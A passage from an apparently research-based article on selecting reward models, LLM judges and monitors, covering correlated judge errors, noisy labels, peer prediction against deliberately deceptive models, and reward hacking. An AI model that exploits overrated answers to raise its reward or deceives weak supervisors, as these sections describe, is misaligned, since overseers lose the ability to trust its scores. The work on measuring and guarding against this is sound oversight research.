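Training loss does carry some information about accuracy. In another replay, without the starting estimates, the researchers ran all four reward models on each pair and credited the chosen one if its loss was no higher than the average of the four. Accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.72%, because the comparison no longer depended on how hard the pair was. However, running all four models on every pair requires the extra computation that routing was meant to avoid.

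*LASeR* used Qwen about half the time on users' requests for help with mathematics, and used OLMo and Eurus more on creative writing. This fits the models' RewardBench scores, which LASeR did not use. Qwen scores higher than both on reasoning and almost 40 points lower on chat. The researchers made selection easier by putting only one kind of request in each batch.

Another experiment replaced the training loss with the accuracy of the chosen answers minus the accuracy of the rejected ones, a signal closer to what a user wants. The average result fell to 73.87%, below random choice. The signal may have been too sparse to learn from, because it is zero for every pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

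The usual regret theorems for LinUCB and Thompson sampling do not cover either system, because the theorems assume that each reward model's expected credit is a fixed linear function of the context. In both systems the language model changes as it trains, so the same reward model can receive different credit on the same prompt later in training. LASeR's context also changes, because the language model computes it. Even if the assumption held, LASeR would have too little data for a useful bound. Ten rounds of the StrategyQA training questions make about 1,200 batches, and LinUCB must estimate 4,096 coefficients for each of the four reward models.

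The Exp3 version of LASeR comes closer, since Exp3 doesn't need a linear function. With a well-chosen learning rate, four reward models and 1,200 batches, its bound on average regret is about 0.10 per batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this is regret in training loss, and like the bound for an agent that adapts to being blocked, it covers only the cases that arose in this run. Low regret therefore doesn't imply that the trained model is nearly as good as it would have been with the best reward model alone.

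### Paying only for judges that add information

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) avoids substitute signals by choosing the judges before deployment, on a small set of cases with reference labels. The selection is therefore offline, but it addresses the same decision. The pool has up to seven language models as judges and, in some tasks, automatic checks such as hidden software tests. A call to a judge costs 1 unit and an automatic check costs 0.1.

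The method turns the judges' verdicts into a probability by looking up similar cases. Suppose one judge prefers answer A and another prefers answer B. If A was the better answer in 70% of the labelled cases with this pattern of verdicts, the prediction is 0.7. The method then builds a panel step by step:

1. It measures how much each unused judge would reduce the squared error of the predictions on labelled cases that it has set aside.
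2. It subtracts a charge for the judge's cost.
3. It adds the judge with the largest net gain if that gain exceeds a threshold, normally 0.005, and stops otherwise.
4. It repeats the search within each declared kind of case, so that a judge can join the panel for that kind only.

With unlimited data, the gain from adding a judge equals the average squared change in the prediction, so it is never negative. If a judge splits a group of cases predicted at 70% into two equal halves predicted at 77% and 63%, the gain is 0.0049, just under the threshold. Adding an exact copy of a judge already on the panel gains nothing.

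With limited data, adding judges can make predictions worse. The table shows the squared error on fresh test cases, averaged over ten random splits. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 on yes-or-no labels.

| Task | Best single judge | All judges, by pattern | Selected panel (cost) | All judges, trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of mathematical reasoning | 0.2350 | 0.2106 | 0.2137 (2.90) | 0.1963 |
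| Code that may fail hidden tests | 0.0226 | 0.0158 | 0.0097 (1.52) | 0.0067 |
| Jailbreak safety | 0.1183 | 0.1291 | 0.1094 (2.29) | 0.1069 |
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 0.2180 | 0.2118 | 0.1884 (3.46) | 0.1804 |
| RewardBench preferences | 0.0308 | 0.0280 | 0.0291 (1.80) | 0.0201 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.2321 | 0.2462 | 0.2321 (1.00) | 0.2286 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.0450 | 0.0601 | 0.0450 (1.00) | 0.0446 |
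| Competition mathematics | 0.0731 | 0.0537 | 0.0678 (1.70) | 0.0536 |

The selected panel beats the best single judge on six tasks and consists of a single judge on the other two. On LLMBar, its accuracy is 73.3%, against 68.2% for the best single judge. But the regression in the last column, which learns how much weight to give each judge, has the lowest error on every task. It costs between 5 and 7 units per case. The selected panel costs between half and almost 90% less, but its error is somewhat higher. Running all the judges and training the combination is the better choice if calls cost little compared with mistakes.

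Looking up the pattern of verdicts does badly with all seven judges, probably because seven yes-or-no verdicts can form 128 patterns, many with few labelled cases. The trained combination needs only about one weight per judge.

Simpler selection can also match the method. Zhu and colleagues compared it with panels of the same size, chosen by the judges' individual accuracy or by how differently they voted. Their method beat the best of these panels in five of ten settings, tied in two and lost in three. The ten settings include LLMBar with three different lead judges. The wins came on code, jailbreak safety and LLMBar, where some judges help only with particular kinds of case, such as pairs in which a bad answer imitates a good one.

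The method's clearest advantage is that it isn't affected by duplicate judges. Adding four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool didn't change the selected panel. A jury that weights judges by their estimated reliability treated the copies as independent votes, so its error rose from 0.2058 to 0.2860. A developer whose pool contains several prompts for the same language model has a milder form of this problem.

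The choice of specialists is less reliable. On LLMBar, the specialists listed as typical each appeared in only five or six of the ten random splits. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.02 cut the cost from 3.46 to 2.00 and also reduced the error from 0.1884 to 0.1834, so some of the extra judges had probably looked useful only by luck. For jailbreak safety, the reported cost also leaves out a GPT-4 classifier whose output helps decide which judges to call. The method treats that output as already available, but a developer who has to run the classifier must add its cost.

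Regret theorems do not cover this method because it chooses the panel once and never updates it. If future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the error on fresh test cases directly estimates the panel's future error. The test error is also closer to what the user cares about than GPT-4's approval or a training loss, because it measures how far the panel's predictions are from the reference labels.

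## What if the reference labels are wrong, or come from another AI?

A wrong reference label makes a correct verdict count as an error, or an error count as correct. The regret theorems still hold, but only for the recorded losses. Philosophers who defend following the best track record also assume that past outcomes were recorded correctly.

Sometimes people disagree about what the label should be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked language models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli used their most common answer as the reference label. On the most disputed questions, people split almost evenly among the three answers, so a model could be marked wrong for an answer that about a third of them gave.

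On other tasks, the reviewer can't tell whether the work is correct. A reviewer who can't follow a long proof may approve it because it looks competent, and the label then measures how convincing the proof is.

Developers also use models to produce the labels, as AEGIS did with GPT-4. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model's labels.

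### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability r, regardless of the case and of what the evaluators say about it. An evaluator with true accuracy a matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − r), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)r. Its measured accuracy is the sum,

r + a(1 − 2r).

With r at 10%, a monitor that is 94% accurate scores 85.2% and one that is 90% accurate scores 82%. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. At r = 50% every monitor scores 50%, and when r is above 50% the order reverses.

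Smaller gaps take more cases to detect. A paired test of monitors C and D, which had error rates of 6.0% and 5.4%, needed about 4,800 transcripts. With 10% of the labels wrong at random, it would need about 7,500.

Exponential weights also tolerates this kind of noise. The weights depend only on past labels, so the next label is equally likely to be wrong whatever the weights are. On average, the recorded gap between the rule's loss and any monitor's loss is therefore 1 − 2r times the true gap, and the true regret is at most the usual bound divided by 1 − 2r. For ten monitors and 10,000 transcripts, the bound rises from 107 errors to 134 when r = 0.1. The developer doesn't need to know r to use the rule. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) proves a bound of the same form with a larger constant, and shows that no rule can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2r) in its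 model.

They also show that regret can grow in proportion to the number of cases if the noise varies between cases and options and the learner can't see how much there is. In a fixed test, a few label errors can also lead to the wrong choice if they mostly favor one monitor. C alone was right on 80 of the 10,000 transcripts, and D alone was right on 140. If 31 labels are wrong, all on transcripts that only D got right, C appears to be right alone on 111 and D on 109, so an error rate of 0.3% puts the worse monitor ahead. This could happen if D is better precisely because it catches problems that reviewers miss.

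### Labels that share an evaluator's mistakes

The damage is larger when the source of the labels makes the same mistakes as one of the candidates. Suppose an AI supplies the reference labels and errs on 10% of transcripts. Monitor X is 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of the reference's. Monitor Y is only 85% accurate, and it makes every mistake that the reference makes, plus some of its own. Over 10,000 transcripts, their expected results are:

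| | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 9,000 transcripts with a correct label | 900 | 500 |
| Errors on the 1,000 transcripts with a wrong label | 100 | 1,000 |
| True errors | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors on the record | 1,800 | 500 |

X agrees with the reference 82% of the time and Y 95% of the time, so any rule that selects by past agreement will choose Y. X would still have the better record by luck about 4% of the time with 25 labelled transcripts, and about 0.1% of the time with 100. More labels from the same source only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. Exponential weights would also converge on Y, with low regret on the recorded losses.

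In general, if an evaluator errs at rate e, the reference errs at rate r, and both err together on a share s of cases, they agree on a share

1 − e − r + 2s.

Each mistake that the evaluator shares with the reference removes two disagreements, one from the evaluator's error and one from the reference's. A monitor that was never wrong would agree with the reference on 90% of transcripts, so it would also lose to Y. By the formula, an evaluator gets a better record than a perfect one whenever more than half of its errors are also errors in the reference.

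### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that gave the right answer would then all be marked wrong.

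Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used as a judge in this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A stronger model loses credit, as the perfect monitor did, whenever it is right and the answer key is wrong.

Two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts always agree when both are wrong, so the important figure is how often that happens. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means two judges always err on the same cases.

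At error rates of about 8%, this implies that when one of these judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. If one of them supplied the reference labels, another would match about 94% of them, while a perfect judge would match only 92%. The correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and at the lower end the perfect judge would score slightly higher. But a developer who used one leading model's labels to choose among other models could not count on recognising a much better judge.

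Taking the labels from a different company's model doesn't seem to help. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Frontier judges' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), but the small models were only about 66% accurate. With one of them as the reference, a perfect judge would score only about 0.8 points higher than a 92% accurate judge, instead of 8.

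A majority vote among several models has the same problem. Kohli compared nine models from seven families with the human majority on 1,000 questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was 72% accurate, about the same as the best single model, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The amount of human disagreement on each question explained only 7% of that gap. Kohli used a standard formula for correlated observations, k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation), to calculate how many independent judges would be equivalent to k correlated ones. At the average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

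Judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges, who did not have the correct solutions, mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They measured the similarity between judge and model separately, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, as agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce if their errors were independent.

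The correlation between the scores a judge gave models and its similarity to those models averaged 0.84. This is partly because better models are more similar to good judges, but with accuracy held fixed the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model was 41% accurate and the Llama model 51%.

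Goel and colleagues point out that they showed a correlation, not a cause. They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models in their study are now old, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that much stronger models still have this problem.

### The same selection rule under three judges

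A selection rule can converge smoothly even when its labels are wrong. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) picks one of three language models for each prompt with LinUCB, the bandit rule that LASeR used for reward models. An AI judge scores each answer, and those scores form the track record. To test whether the results depended on the judge, Taberner-Miller reran the selection using the same answers to 2,000 prompts, scored separately by DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

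After a practice period on 672 prompts, the rule had 52% less regret than random choice with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 54% less with GPT-4.1-mini and 61% less with Claude. But in each run, the same judge supplied the feedback and the scores used to measure regret. If a judge gives answers higher scores for being long, the rule will learn to pick models that write long ones, and its regret on that judge's scores will fall.

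The judges agreed on the average ranking, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, Mistral Large second and Llama 3.1 8B third. They agreed much less on individual prompts. The other two judges picked the same best answer as DeepSeek-R1 on about half of the prompts, whereas random picks would match a third of the time.

Taberner-Miller reports that choosing DeepSeek-R1's favourite answer on every prompt earns at least 97.4% of the highest score possible under either of the other judges, but using Gemini for every prompt earns more. DeepSeek-R1's favourites average 0.955 by GPT-4.1-mini's scores and 0.923 by Claude's, while Gemini's answers average 0.964 and 0.928. Gemini's answers also score higher in every other pairing of judges, so choosing answers by one judge's preferences on single prompts gave no gain by another's standards. Most scores are close to the maximum, so tiny differences often decide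 which answer is the favourite.

The test therefore supports the average ranking more strongly than the choices for each prompt. Even the ranking could reflect a preference that all three judges share. Taberner-Miller did not compare the judges' scores with human preferences and leaves that to future work.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If evaluators' errors are independent, a developer can work out how accurate each one is from their agreement alone. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of case. Let u be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that u is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges with independent errors then agree on a share (1 + u₁u₂)/2 of cases. Doubling their agreement and subtracting 1 gives c₁₂ = u₁u₂, and the three pairs of judges give three such equations. Solving them for the first judge gives

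u₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then u₁² is 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. The equations also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the developer has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It lets each judge have different error rates for different true labels, and it works by repeated estimation:

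1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at its label.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates against these guesses.
3. Use those error rates to calculate how probable each label is on each case, giving more weight to judges that seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Both methods assume that judges make mistakes independently of one another once the true label is fixed. When this is false, the accuracy estimates can be wrong, as they are for monitors X and Y. The AI that supplies the reference labels, treated as a third judge, agrees with X on 82% of transcripts and with Y on 95%, while X and Y agree on 78%. From these rates, the formula estimates the reference's accuracy at 101% (truly 90%), Y's at 94% (truly 85%) and X's at 82% (truly 90%).

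A developer who sees an estimated accuracy above 100% at least knows that something is wrong. If Y shared only 80% of the reference's errors and still had the same accuracy, the estimates would be 98%, 92% and 83%. These are all possible accuracies, but they rank the monitors in the same wrong order.

Kohli tried both Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting on the nine models. Even with access to the correct labels, the methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

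*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) finds every set of results that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, without assuming that their errors are independent. This gives ranges instead of single estimates. For example, if two judges disagree on 22% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 22%, so they can't both be 90% accurate. Their agreement on the other 78% doesn't show that they are right, because they could both be wrong.

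Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, tries to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0.

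Under the theory's assumptions, no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others answer honestly. The basic theorem assumes that the models and the expert share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for large pools whose beliefs vary within limits, but their theorems don't cover models that collude.

In the peer prediction experiments, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert, the model that predicts the others' answers, had only 135 million parameters. The scores worked better than the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge. But the experiments tested deception that the researchers had introduced, and honest mistakes are a different problem. Under the theorem, a model is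 rewarded for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is false. If most models hold the same misconception, an answer that repeats it may help the expert predict the others' answers and so earn a good score.

### What a small trusted sample adds

A developer can find shared mistakes by having careful experts label a random sample of cases. The developer can also use this sample to correct accuracy scores for errors in the AI's labels. If the sample shows that the reference is wrong on 10% of cases, the formula for random errors turns a measured accuracy m into (m − 0.1)/0.8. This changes X's score from 82% to 90%, which is its true accuracy, but changes Y's from 95% to an impossible 106%, because Y tends to make the same mistakes as the reference.

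*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a similar correction for a judge that grades a model's answers, using separate error rates for right and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 60% of a model's answers overall, the model's true accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models this way is more fragile than scoring one, because the correction may not hold equally well for both. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

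To choose between X and Y, it is simpler to ignore the AI's labels and compare the monitors on the trusted sample. A paired test needs about 690 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting X's 5-point lead, and the experts need to label only the 150 or so on which the monitors disagree. Those 150 labels are more useful than 10,000 from the AI, which wrongly rank Y above X. Even the best weighted combination of the two kinds of label would reduce the number of trusted labels needed by only about 5%. Kohli cites a more general result by Dorner and colleagues (2025), that no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

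Hossain and colleagues use trusted examples to estimate the accuracy of several rules for combining judges' votes, then pick the rule with the highest estimate. On eight datasets of factual claims, with 100 human-labelled examples per dataset, this method chose a plain majority vote every time. They therefore present it as a safeguard against an unsuitable voting rule, not as a replacement for majority voting.

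If the experts skip transcripts they find hard to label, the sample leaves out the cases where the AI's labels are most likely to be wrong. On tasks beyond the experts' skill, a developer can plant flaws in otherwise sound work and count how many each monitor finds. The labels are then correct by construction, but planted flaws, like staged attacks, may be easier to spot than real ones.

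## Does the more accurate reward model train the better model?

A reward model's past accuracy predicts fairly well how good it will be at picking among finished answers, but much less well how good a language model will become by training on the reward model's scores.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The adjusted model writes new answers, the reward model scores those, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

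average score − λ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the n answers, and accuracy measures ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on two things that accuracy doesn't measure: how far apart the scores are, and how the reward model scores answers that the language model has not yet learned to write.

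### What a benchmark score predicts

*RewardBench 2* tested both uses. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For the best-of-n test, one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, so this correlation is weaker evidence about which of two leading models a point or two apart would pick better answers.

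For the reinforcement learning test, the researchers trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark accuracy anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about that score.

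Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse. They were built from a different base model than the language model being trained, and often failed to improve it at all. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The paper therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than download the model itself, and concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Its results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show whether a language model improved at first and then got worse.

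### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a language model very slowly. Suppose a language model gives a good answer to a prompt with probability p and a mediocre one otherwise, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and training adjusts z. If the good answer scores Δ higher than the mediocre one, the average score rises with z at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, and each training step raises z by the learning rate times this slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising p from 50% to 90% takes about 133/Δ steps.

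Reward models U and V both rank the good answer above the mediocre one. U scores them 1.00 and 0.99, so training takes about 13,300 steps. V scores them 1 and −1, and training takes about 66 steps.

If there were only two answers, the developer could fix this by stretching U's scores. With a third answer, gibberish that the language model almost never writes, the problem can remain even when both reward models use the same scale. If U gives gibberish −1 and V gives it 0, both models' scores already run from −1 to 1, so putting them on a common scale changes nothing. U ranks all three pairs correctly, while V wrongly prefers gibberish to the mediocre answer. V still trains the language model 200 times faster, because nearly all of U's range separates gibberish from the answers that the language model does write. U is the better choice for best-of-n, since a gap of 0.01 is enough to pick the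 right answer.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. Raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, whether the reward is the score used in training or the true quality of the answers. In the example, U's variance is 40,000 times smaller than V's, so the minimum time is 34 times as long, and the actual time is 200 times as long.

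The proof starts from the fact that the slope of the average score shrinks with the variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so training that starts slowly cannot suddenly speed up. They also prove that for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. For this second theorem, they assume a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer.

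They then trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, treating the scores of a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers. For a sixth, the researchers compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so its accuracy was 100% but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Training with the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Even ArmoRM's original scores raised it more slowly than one of the imperfect models did during the first two passes through the data.

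After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The negative correlation is based on six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so it doesn't show that accuracy does harm. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

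High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several language models, the reward model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but this gain did not carry over to the true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model.

A developer can measure reward variance before training and without labels, by having the language model write several answers to each training prompt and scoring them with the reward model. This takes far less compute than a training run. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to all the answers is a poor choice, however accurate it is.

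### Same record, opposite results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that explain their reasons in writing before they choose between two answers. Their accuracy was almost identical on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B (%) | RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

The researchers used each reward model to train the same model, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions, and tested it at intervals on mathematics, science, programming and general requests. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no warning of the collapse.

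Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct verdicts given for bad reasons. In their example, a user is upset after a failed presentation, and the reward model prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points. The verdict is right, but a language model trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that missed the point, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasons against reference explanations that it had also written or compiled. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in the same way, and it had the lowest rate of bad reasons, as expected when a model grades itself.

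They then correlated the accuracy of each of seven reward models with the performance of the language model trained with it. The correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.38 depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

The weak correlations for accuracy come mostly from RRM-32B, the one reward model that would have done serious damage. Its accuracy did not predict this. Without RRM-32B, the published averages for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. Accuracy was a fairly good guide among those six, though that is a small sample and all six are versions of Qwen3.

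In a better test of the explanation, the researchers changed only how they trained the reward model. They rewarded one version of Qwen3-14B for every correct verdict, and another only when its reasons were also sound. The language model trained with the first version scored 59.4 on average and the one trained with the second scored 61.7, although the two reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed by less than a point. But worse reasons did not always lead to a worse language model. The version trained on verdicts alone gave bad reasons more often than the original Qwen3-14B (46.9% against 40.0%), yet the language model trained with it was no worse than the one trained with the original.

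### How training finds overrated answers

Every reward model overrates some answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including the overrated ones. If training goes on long enough, the true quality of the answers can fall while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

The formula for the penalised objective shows how strong this effect can be. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged, which means that each answer's final probability is proportional to

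starting probability × exp(score/λ).

Suppose the starting model writes a worthless answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model gives that answer a score 0.5 higher than the single score it gives all the others. With λ = 0.05, the weight of the worthless answer grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and it makes up 69% of the trained model's answers. With λ = 0.1, it makes up 1.5%.

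Testing the reward model before training would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,000 answers from the starting model has a 90% chance of not including the worthless answer. Only about 0.02% of random pairs compare that answer with a different one, so the mistake barely lowers the measured accuracy. After training with λ = 0.05, 43% of random pairs do, and the reward model is wrong on all of them.

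Best-of-n also selects for the worthless answer, but much more weakly. With 16 answers per prompt, the worthless answer wins on 0.16% of prompts. A developer would have to draw 10,000 answers per prompt for it to win on 63%.

The choice of reward model affects which answers it will later have to score, because a language model trained with a different reward model would learn to write different answers, with different flaws. Replacing an agent also changes the cases to be judged, but that change happens whichever evaluator is in use. Answers collected before training are therefore never a representative sample of the answers to come, and they become less representative the stronger the training is.

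More accurate reward models are usually less prone to this, as Razin and colleagues point out, and developers commonly stop training after a few passes through the data. The source of the test answers also matters. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on other language models' answers was right on 76% of pairs of such answers, but on only 59% of pairs written by Pythia. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training language models and tended to cause reward hacking. Developers therefore have good reason to test reward models on their own language model's answers, and to label new answers as training proceeds.

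### Regret when the choice changes the cases

The regret theorems still hold under over-optimisation, but they compare evaluators only on the cases that occurred. The same limit applies when an agent adapts to being blocked.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to compare a rule with each option used from the start. Suppose training has T rounds, and the developer picks reward model x_t in round t. The loss in that round can depend on the whole history of choices, so write it as f_t(x_1, …, x_t). Averaging over the rule's random draws, the two measures are:

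regret = sum of f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − lowest sum of f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)

policy regret = sum of f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − lowest sum of f_t(y, …, y)

Each sum runs over all T rounds, and "lowest" means the sum for the single reward model y that minimizes it. In ordinary regret, y replaces only the current round's choice, while in policy regret it replaces all the earlier choices too. The two are equal if the loss depends only on the current choice.

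Suppose the first reward model damages the language model so badly that every later answer has a loss of 1, whichever reward model scores it. Ordinary regret is zero after that, because switching reward models in any single round would not have helped. Policy regret grows by 1 per round if using another reward model from the beginning would have avoided the damage.

This example is also the core of the paper's proof that no rule can guarantee low policy regret. An opponent who knows the rule chooses an option that the rule picks in the first round with probability p. If the rule picks that option in the first round, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every loss is 0. Over T rounds, the rule's expected loss is p(T − 1), while using any other option throughout gives a loss of 0. With ten options, at least one has a p of 10% or more, so policy regret can reach about a tenth of the number of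 rounds, however long the run. The rule cannot learn to avoid this mistake, because it makes its first pick before it has any feedback.

A guarantee is possible if the effects of a choice wear off. Suppose the loss depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues then group the rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The rule picks one option per batch, uses it for the whole batch, and learns only from the average loss. Earlier choices can affect at most the first m rounds of each batch. If R(J) bounds the rule's ordinary regret over J rounds, its policy regret is at most

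τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For Exp3 with ten options, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, using batches of ten rounds gives a policy regret bound of about 3,160, compared with a bound of 679 on its ordinary regret. With the best batch size, the policy regret bound grows as T^(2/3), so the average policy regret still shrinks to zero, but slowly. With a million rounds, the bound is about 0.07 per round.

Language model training doesn't meet this condition, because each update changes the parameters that later updates start from. A developer can meet it by returning to a saved copy of the language model before trying another reward model, but then has to repeat the training.

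The best possible play can also have high ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player earns 1/2 for repeating the option used in the last two rounds and 1 for switching away from it. If the last two choices differed, the player earns 0 regardless of the current choice. Since a 0 follows every 1, nobody can average more than 1/2 for long. A player who never switches averages 1/2 but has an ordinary regret of about T/2 over T rounds, because switching would have earned 1 in each round, given the choices before it.

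The paper's claim that low regret of either kind always comes with high regret of the other is false for the game as described. A player who alternates in pairs (A, A, B, B and so on) also averages 1/2, and on that history using only A or only B would have averaged at most 3/8. The two measures do conflict for the player who never switches.

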